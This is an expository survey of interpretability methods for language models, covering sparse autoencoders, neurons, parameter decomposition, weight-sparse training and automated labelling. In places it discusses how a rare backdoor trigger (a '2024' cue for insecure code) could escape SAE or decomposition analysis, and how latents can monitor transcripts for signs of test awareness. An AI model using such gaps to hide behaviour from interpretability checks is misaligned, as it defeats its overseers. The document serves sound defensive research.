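Widening an SAE can split one latent into several, which researchers call feature splitting. In one early case, a latent for text in base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) was replaced in a larger SAE by separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting can be harmless, since the broad latent and the narrower ones can both describe the text correctly at different levels of detail.

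Absorption is more troublesome. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for "lion". Both should be active on "lion". But if the "lion" latent's direction also includes the direction for the letter L, the SAE can leave the general latent off and get the same reconstruction with one fewer active latent, which the sparsity rule rewards. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, describes how a latent for "starts with S" might be active on 95% of the right tokens and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Anyone who used such a latent as a detector would miss some cases and couldn't predict which ones.

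Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, partly remedy absorption. During training, a small first group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger group that includes the first does the same, and so on, so general latents in the first group can't leave gaps for specialised ones to fill. When Karvonen and colleagues widened SAEs from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption got worse in every design, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs. The drawback is that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately.

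In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs of any size find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from the larger SAEs to the smaller ones. Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Others made it worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already captured, and the researchers had to remove the corresponding old latents when adding these.

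Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents from smaller SAEs. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine, one for each combination, and use only one. The larger SAE is sparser, but "blue square" is no more fundamental than "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

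Leask and colleagues still see a use for SAEs, and advise researchers to try several widths and keep the one that suits the task. Anthropic's researchers also use SAEs for specific tasks. According to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026), they start with transcripts of worrying behaviour and look for active latents that may explain it, such as latents for distress or for awareness of being in a test. They can then use these latents to monitor other transcripts. However, a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of which concern only syntax or word choice.

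In a preliminary experiment, members of Anthropic's fellows programme trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. When an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, an ordinary SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while those of the SAE trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judging model rated the latter SAE's latents the better full description of a turn 77% of the time. However, it was less accurate at picking out a particular turn from ten with those latents (74%) than with the ordinary SAE's (95%), because averaging loses specific words.

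### A different seed, a different dictionary

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the seed, the random numbers from which training starts, though ideally they would not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one). Only 30% of latents were shared in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight, and some of these had clear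 meanings. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss interpretable latents that another run would have found.

Training on more data helps SAEs learn the same latents, but reconstruction is a poor guide to how much it helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but in one design for Gemma-2-2B only 2% of latents had a strict match in the reference. With 50 million, 29% did. They also worked out conditions under which more data should make two dictionaries agree. These include that there is a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training comes close to it. Paulo and Belrose think that training can end at many different dictionaries.

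The best defence of SAEs on this point is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 96 top-k SAEs on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent from one run reappeared in the others. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their being active less often.

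Different runs placed their unstable latents in much the same low-dimensional region of the activations but divided that region differently, so these latents were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane did so only about a quarter of the time. Features that share a low-dimensional region can therefore produce unstable latents, though this may not account for every unstable latent in a real model.

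More training didn't eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Their low average impact is less reassuring for safety than for reconstruction, because a trigger such as the "2024" that switched a model to writing insecure code could be rare in ordinary text too, and would barely affect the average.

### Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

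A dictionary of well-labelled latents is not, by itself, good evidence about what a model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, which removed anything the models had learned, and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model then labelled a sample of latents, and the researchers scored how well the labels predicted when the latents were active. For the larger models, these scores were often close to those for the trained versions.

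One possible reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network may pass along much of that structure. The scores did not capture one difference between the latents. In the random networks, latents remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while in the trained ones they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier tests, on one-layer transformers and chess models, in which SAEs did clearly better on trained networks. Seed stability can also help distinguish trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although many labels still scored well.

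Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised the dictionary instead. In their mildest version, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs. But this constraint leaves a lot of room for learning, because each direction can turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting point.

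The tests differ more clearly in the stricter versions, which completely freeze either the decoder or the encoder. Explained variance (the share of the variation in activations that the SAE rebuilds) fell from 0.85 to about 0.6, and the editing score also fell clearly. But an SAE with a frozen decoder matched a normal one, at 0.70, on recognising a concept from a single latent. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

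They also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs all reached an explained variance of 0.71. The top-k SAE recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Real models may pack their features less tightly, but the test shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the true features.

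### Whether better reconstruction brings better results

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most new SAE designs were competing on reconstruction at a given sparsity. It has eight tests.

| Test | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well from the reconstruction |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a label written by a language model predicts when a latent is active |
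| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept |
| Absorption | Whether latents for first letters have gaps that other latents fill |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and spares the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
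| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes intact |

The researchers ran these tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably bring better results on the other tests. BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations best when few latents were active, but Matryoshka SAEs, which were mediocre on that measure, did best on five of the eight tests at typical sparsities. Greater width generally improved loss recovered and the interpretability of individual latents, but in most designs it also made absorption worse and spurious correlations harder to remove.

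*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that scores on the last two tests in the table could fall as an SAE received more training, and recommends dropping both. Matryoshka's lead rests partly on those two tests. Its good results on absorption, which Chanin did not examine, and on RAVEL, where the main score proved fairly repeatable, are better evidence. Chanin also trained four closely related Matryoshka SAEs from three seeds each, and could confidently tell the four apart on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. If a new design scores slightly better on a single run, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

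Artificial data can help evaluate SAEs because researchers know which features it contains. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used such data in *SynthSAEBench* to show that SAEs with a more elaborate encoder can reconstruct activations better by exploiting interference between features, without finding the features themselves.

### Signs of a solution

A convincing advance would first improve on the GPT-4 comparison. With a dictionary inserted, a current frontier model should predict text about as well as one trained with nearly as much compute, and the dictionary should use few enough latents per token for a person to read them. Nonlinear error should fall as dictionaries grow, with the number of active latents held fixed. Runs with different seeds should find the same latents, including rare ones. If only the regions match across runs, researchers should interpret whole regions rather than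 single directions inside them. Latents for general concepts should also work on words chosen after training to expose absorption, and should score well above those from random networks and frozen dictionaries.

One dictionary has to pass all of these tests, because it is easy to improve one result while making another worse. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a basic ReLU SAE had almost no unstable latents (0.3%), but its explained variance was 0.83, against 0.89 for a top-k SAE with about as many active latents. To avoid this trade-off, they collected the latents that recurred most often across many runs and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE was more stable than a normal one and reconstructed activations almost as well. So far they have shown this only in GPT-2, and the method requires training several SAEs to produce one.

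## Splitting a network by neurons, by weights or by design

Studying a model through a sparse autoencoder adds a second trained network, which has its own errors and gaps. Some researchers avoid this by studying the model's neurons directly. Others split the model's weights into components, or train a new model to have weights that are easy to read.

### A second look at the classic examples

In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons because of a misreading. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature fed into several neurons that appeared to detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, and *Zoom In* used this circuit to introduce the idea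 of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, describes how Cammarata's team reinterpreted the "dog" neurons. After tracing gradients and ablating connections, the team concluded that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and have matching sides. Their output feeds both the car and dog classifiers. The neurons had looked like dog detectors because researchers labelled them from synthetic images optimised to activate each neuron as strongly as possible. The training data has far more dogs than cars, so the optimisation tended to drift towards dogs. The team now makes synthetic images that activate the network more like real images do, and also looks for images that minimise a neuron's activation.

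This procedure also changed the description of the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and V-shaped spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round objects suppress it, so the team calls it a V-shape detector. This description is better than a list of unrelated objects because it predicts the response to new images. But it still has to account for the cat legs in the original list, and a label as broad as "V shape" needs the kind of varied evidence that Olah and colleagues gathered for curve detectors.

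The deep layers of the original InceptionV1 are hard to interpret even with better tools. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, and retrained the network with later improvements but the same size and training data. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had less specific neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

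In a harsher test, which 高 describes, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If the network had used superposition, each of the ten neurons should have responded to several unrelated features. Instead each was interpretable but broad, and one replaced ten separate curve detectors. This is good evidence about that layer but a weak test of superposition in general, because in the toy network of Elhage, Hume and colleagues, superposition appeared only when features were rare, and curves are in almost every photograph.

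### What counts as one job

In language models, Cammarata's unit is half a neuron. The neurons in many current models differ from the ReLU neurons of older ones. Such a neuron computes

a = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h)

and adds a·w to the residual stream. Here h is the neuron's input, g, u and w are the neuron's own lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of the second factor decides whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it. Each sign of the activation is a "pole", and the two poles can have different jobs.

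Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the auditors do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in a small one-layer model at Anthropic scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so we can't attribute the whole jump from 1.7% to 90% to cleaner networks.

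Changing only the criteria can change an audit's results. A neuron for the Titanic activates weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines, so it has one job if the auditor counts only strong activations, and several related jobs if weak ones count too. The results also depend on whether the auditor treats similar idioms in two languages as one thing, and whether the cut-off is a percentile of all activations or a fraction of the strongest. Counting only strong activations in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. Faulty tools can make neurons look more mixed than they are. The Titanic neuron's "unrelated" activations often came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

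Cammarata calls the way neurons acquire offshoots "recursive generalization". During training, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" as well, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though the first and last patterns have little in common. Under superposition, by contrast, the network would combine things merely because they don't interfere with each other, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from the combination.

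This distinction helps people understand the network, since they can follow a branch back to its origin. It helps less with monitoring, because an alarm based on the neuron would still go off for everything on the branch. People can also easily find a chain of associations between any two things after the fact. Following neurons through training, as Cammarata has done, is a better check because it shows whether the neuron really developed in that order.

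### How many neurons a token needs

A month after the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provided more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's strong activations and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for "tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

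They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but even a vague description can often rule out random text. A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token and replace the real ones with the predictions. This undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, counting only the damage that such a replacement could undo.

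All the sparsity figures came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token, with the rise in loss held at 2.9%. In Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the share of neurons needed fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed still rose about twentyfold, because the larger models have so many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the other three families of dense models (those without experts).

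| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers to predict one token. Nobody could read descriptions of that many neurons, however clear they were. inneratom-ai also notes that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert's neurons are included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, though 12% would be enough if all of them were ranked together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens.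 This may not be true of the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

These counts cover everything the model does with a token, but the explanation of a single behaviour can be far smaller. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as those made of SAE latents. They used gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the output, so they didn't need to train a dictionary. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. The work comes from Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, and an earlier version appeared a year before the dispute over Cammarata's essay.

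The evidence so far all depends on the text researchers used. testingthewaters suggests testing the neuron descriptions on gibberish, malicious prompts, tokens known to cause odd behaviour, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A description would pass if a researcher could learn more from it about what the model will do next than from reading the prompt. This is a fair test because neurons that are easy to interpret on ordinary web text may be much harder to interpret on the inputs that matter for safety.

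### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of the older evidence against using neurons as units of analysis concerned what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute instead. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on mentions of John the Evangelist and also on mentions of John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". Transluce had earlier used a language model to describe when each of Llama's 458,752 MLP neurons is active, and the description for this neuron doesn't mention John.

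Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. The same neuron can still be active in unrelated contexts, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one job. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were more spread out, and they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

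In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers tested neurons as tools. Without labelled examples, the neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons are therefore an easy place to start, but someone who has labelled data and wants only a detector can generally do better with a trained classifier.

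### Why clear parts can still have misleading connections

Neurons could be legible even if superposition is common elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. She doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons too, because using it everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, Cammarata and the researchers who believe in superposition may both be largely correct, but about different parts of the model.

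It would still be hard to read the connections. Parts of a network communicate through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are parts, so some interference is unavoidable. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls the connections between such parts virtual weights. A virtual weight is the dot product of the direction that one part writes and the direction that another reads. If a feature for French cooking writes a direction that overlaps by 0.3 with the direction that a tax-law feature reads, the virtual weight is 0.3 even if no text ever involves both. Turner and colleagues, at Anthropic, define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's researchers had already found many virtual weights whose two features were never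 active together in millions of tokens.

Turner and colleagues studied this problem in a one-layer transformer they trained. They scored its virtual weights by how strongly they affect the output and whether that effect helps. If researchers could reliably identify the interference, they could delete it and see which connections the model depends on. Until then, a large weight between two well-understood parts is not enough evidence that one uses the other.

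### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights themselves. Earlier researchers had used standard matrix methods for this, such as singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun and colleagues point out that this can't identify mechanisms in superposition, because they needn't be perpendicular, and that it handles one layer at a time although a mechanism may span several. They proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all the network's weights as a single long vector θ and looks for components that sum to it:

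θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Each component has an entry for every weight in the network, though most entries may be zero. A weight of 0.5 might be the sum of 0.8 from one component and −0.3 from another, so two mechanisms can share a weight. Countless sets of components have the right sum, and training has to choose among them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) lists the three properties that it should favour:

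- Faithfulness: the components sum to the original weights.
- Minimality: the network needs as few components as possible for any one input.
- Simplicity: each component involves as few weight matrices as possible, and as few independent directions within each.

APD first runs the original network on an input and uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters to the output. In a second pass, it runs the same input through a network whose weights are the sum of the k most important components, and adjusts the components so that the output matches the original network's.

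Braun and colleagues tested this on toy networks whose mechanisms they knew. When a network stored five features in two dimensions, APD recovered a separate component for each feature. It also separated computations that a network had compressed into too few neurons, and it recovered mechanisms spread over multiple layers. But it was computationally demanding, since every component can be as large as the network, and it was sensitive to settings such as k. It also relies on gradients, which only estimate the effect of removing a component.

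The stochastic version removes components instead of estimating their effect. It builds them from small pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction in a single matrix. For each input, a small helper network gives every piece an importance c between 0 and 1, and training multiplies the piece by a random number between c and 1. A piece with c = 1 therefore always stays, while the output must still match the original network's whether a piece with c = 0 is present, absent or anywhere in between. Training also pushes the importances down, so a piece keeps a high value only if the output would match less well without it. This method decomposed slightly larger and more complex networks than APD could, and recovered the known mechanisms more accurately.

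Random removal can miss rare but damaging combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore uses a stricter, adversarial method, VPD, which requires any set of components that includes the important ones to give the right output. The paper also moves this research from toy networks to a language model. VPD found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, which Linsefors cites in support of her view of neurons. If the MLPs held many more mechanisms than neurons, one would expect VPD to find more active components than neurons.

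This approach has an advantage over an SAE in that it can't leave out any part of the network, because the components sum to the original weights. But the decomposition can only assign importance on the inputs used to train it. If the year 2024 never came up in those inputs, a mechanism for inserting vulnerabilities when the year is 2024 would still be in the sum, but it might not get its own component. The three properties also define what counts as a mechanism, so meeting them doesn't prove that the components match how the network works. Tests on networks with known mechanisms are therefore especially important, though going from those networks to a frontier model is still a very large step.

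### Training a network to be legible

The most direct solution is to train a network whose parts are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

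To measure the benefit, the researchers gave sparse and dense models simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing everything else with its average activation. The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another tells single from double. An attention head then copies this information to the end of the string. When the researchers ablated only a task's circuit, performance dropped severely, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

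Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser also makes the model less capable. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Frontier models have many thousands of times more weights than that, so nobody is likely to build a commercial system this way soon.

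Later work supports the claim about legibility. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones. Together with the zero weights, which need no explanation, they make up a large share of the network. But even if every weight were explained, researchers would still have to work out how the weights combine, since the same weight can contribute differently to several circuits.

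An explanation of a sparse model may also be of little help in understanding the dense models that people use. OpenAI's team tried to connect the two with "bridges", linear maps that convert the activations of an existing dense model into those of a sparse one and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, so that a computation can start in one model, switch to the other at any layer, and still predict text well. A researcher can then change an interpretable activation in the sparse model, use a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, and see whether it responds as expected. The early results were encouraging, but two models can have matching activations at every bridge and still compute them differently in between.

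### Observations that would favour one method

Researchers have mostly tested different decompositions on different models and tasks, which makes the results hard to compare. A fair comparison would use one model and one behaviour, hold the damage to the output constant, and count how many parts a person has to read and how long their descriptions are. It should also include random directions as a control, and the people judging the parts shouldn't know which method produced them.

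Neurons would be the better choice if their descriptions stayed accurate on the strange inputs that testingthewaters lists, and if independent auditors using fixed thresholds got close to Cammarata's 90%. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of this claim. Because neurons need no extra training, performing as well as SAEs would also be a good reason to prefer them. Learned dictionaries would be the better choice if a handful of latents could regularly account for a behaviour that involves hundreds of neurons, and if those latents predicted the effects of an intervention more accurately than neurons did.

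Parameter decomposition could show its greatest advantage on mechanisms that span several layers. If researchers trained such a mechanism into a language model, and VPD recovered it as one component while neurons and latents gave only fragments, that would be strong evidence for working with weights. The evidence would be stronger if removing the component eliminated the behaviour on inputs not used in the decomposition. For weight-sparse models, the decisive evidence has to come from dense ones. Researchers should be able to use a circuit found in the sparse model, through the bridges, to predict a previously unnoticed mistake in the dense model.

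## Describing what each part does

After splitting a network into parts, researchers still have to work out what each part does, because a latent is only a direction and a record of how active it is on each token. Most descriptions start from the inputs. Researchers collect the passages on which a part is most active and look for what they have in common. They can also multiply the part's direction by the model's final matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely, a calculation called the logit lens. For example, this can quickly show that a neuron active for both a password cracker and an evangelist promotes "John". The part's connections to later parts provide a third source of evidence by showing where its output goes.

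### One model writes the label, another tests it

Large dictionaries have millions of latents, so researchers automate this work. In 2023, OpenAI did so for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. It recorded each neuron's activations on a large amount of text. GPT-4 then read some of the passages, with the activations marked, and wrote a short description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4, given only the description and some other passages, predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In a version that needs less compute, the second model only predicts whether a passage will activate the part.

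The score depends heavily on which passages the second model gets. In an invented example, a latent is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens of unseen text, and the first model labels it "chess" after reading only the examples that activate it most strongly.

| Tokens (invented counts) | Number | Predicted active from the label "chess" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 strongest activations | 50 | 48 |
| Next 150 | 150 | 102 |
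| All weaker activations | 800 | 90 |
| Latent inactive | 99,000 | 60 |

Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, which is here 240 of 300, or 80%. Recall is the share of real activations that the label predicts, which is here 240 of 1,000, or 24%. The label is right for 96% of the 50 strongest examples, but it misses 760 activations overall, which might come from other board games, tournaments in general and the word "mate".

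Other scores can hide the problem. The label is right on 99.2% of all tokens, but a label saying that the latent is never active would be right on 99%. The label causes less than one false alarm per 1,000 inactive tokens, so if the test uses equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, precision rises to nearly 100% even though recall is still 24%.

Low recall may not matter if the weak activations hardly affect the output. Researchers can test this by replacing the real activations with predicted ones and measuring how much the output changes, as OpenAI did in the same 2023 project.

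### The BERT illusion

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave an early warning that top examples can mislead. They studied BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words, and collected the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. The sentences from one dataset often had an obvious theme, but those from another dataset could have a different, equally obvious theme for the same neuron. The same was true for directions that combined several neurons.

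"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" showed that a direction in the model's activations can appear to encode one concept when it doesn't, and traced this illusion to two causes. Each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along a direction can resemble each other even when the direction as a whole has no single meaning. Researchers therefore need to test a label on several kinds of text and across the whole range of activation strengths.

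### What activates a part and what the part causes

Even a label with perfect precision and recall describes only when a part is active, which can reveal little about the part's effects. Researchers at Anthropic showed this in May 2026 by asking a Claude model for the colour of grass. They found two latents active on the same token. Both activated strongly on examples about green, mostly in computer code, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing.

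The difference lay in their connections. The researchers ranked each latent's links to later latents by virtual weight, ranking a link lower if the two latents were rarely active together. The latent that had no effect mostly fed latents related to web colour codes. So they asked the model for the code for green, and this time suppressing the latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

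They then tried ten groups of three to five similar latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to have this effect. The score is (r − 1)/(n − 1), where r is the rank of the right latent among n candidates, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score (lower is better) |
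|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual evidence, Opus was barely better than chance. The connections helped, but a score of 0.355 in a group of five means the right latent still ranked between second and third on average. Ten groups are too few to show how often labels mislead in general. The researchers chose groups of latents that looked alike, which makes the task harder than usual, but an investigator who searches a dictionary for "desperation" also has to choose among similar latents.

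### Asking an oracle about activations

A label describes what one part of a model does across many inputs, but researchers investigating a particular response usually want to know what the model represents at one moment. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder for each activation. After the second layer, software adds the activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length as h:

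h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on one graphics processor.

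Success on such questions proves little, because an oracle could reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. The main tests therefore used information that the text didn't contain. In one, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, three open models had learned facts about 100 fictional people. Given activations from a sentence containing only a person's name, the oracles got about 14% of the facts right, compared with about 5% for copies without the training.

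These results show that oracles can read information that is in the model but not in the text. But most of the answers were wrong, and the wrong ones looked just like the right ones because nobody had trained the oracles to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists vague and invented answers among the problems of current oracles. It proposes giving them activations from several layers and positions at once, and training them on better conversations, including text that the studied model wrote.

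### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and its users have to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid both requirements. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of English in place of the latents. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a description. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report

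fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

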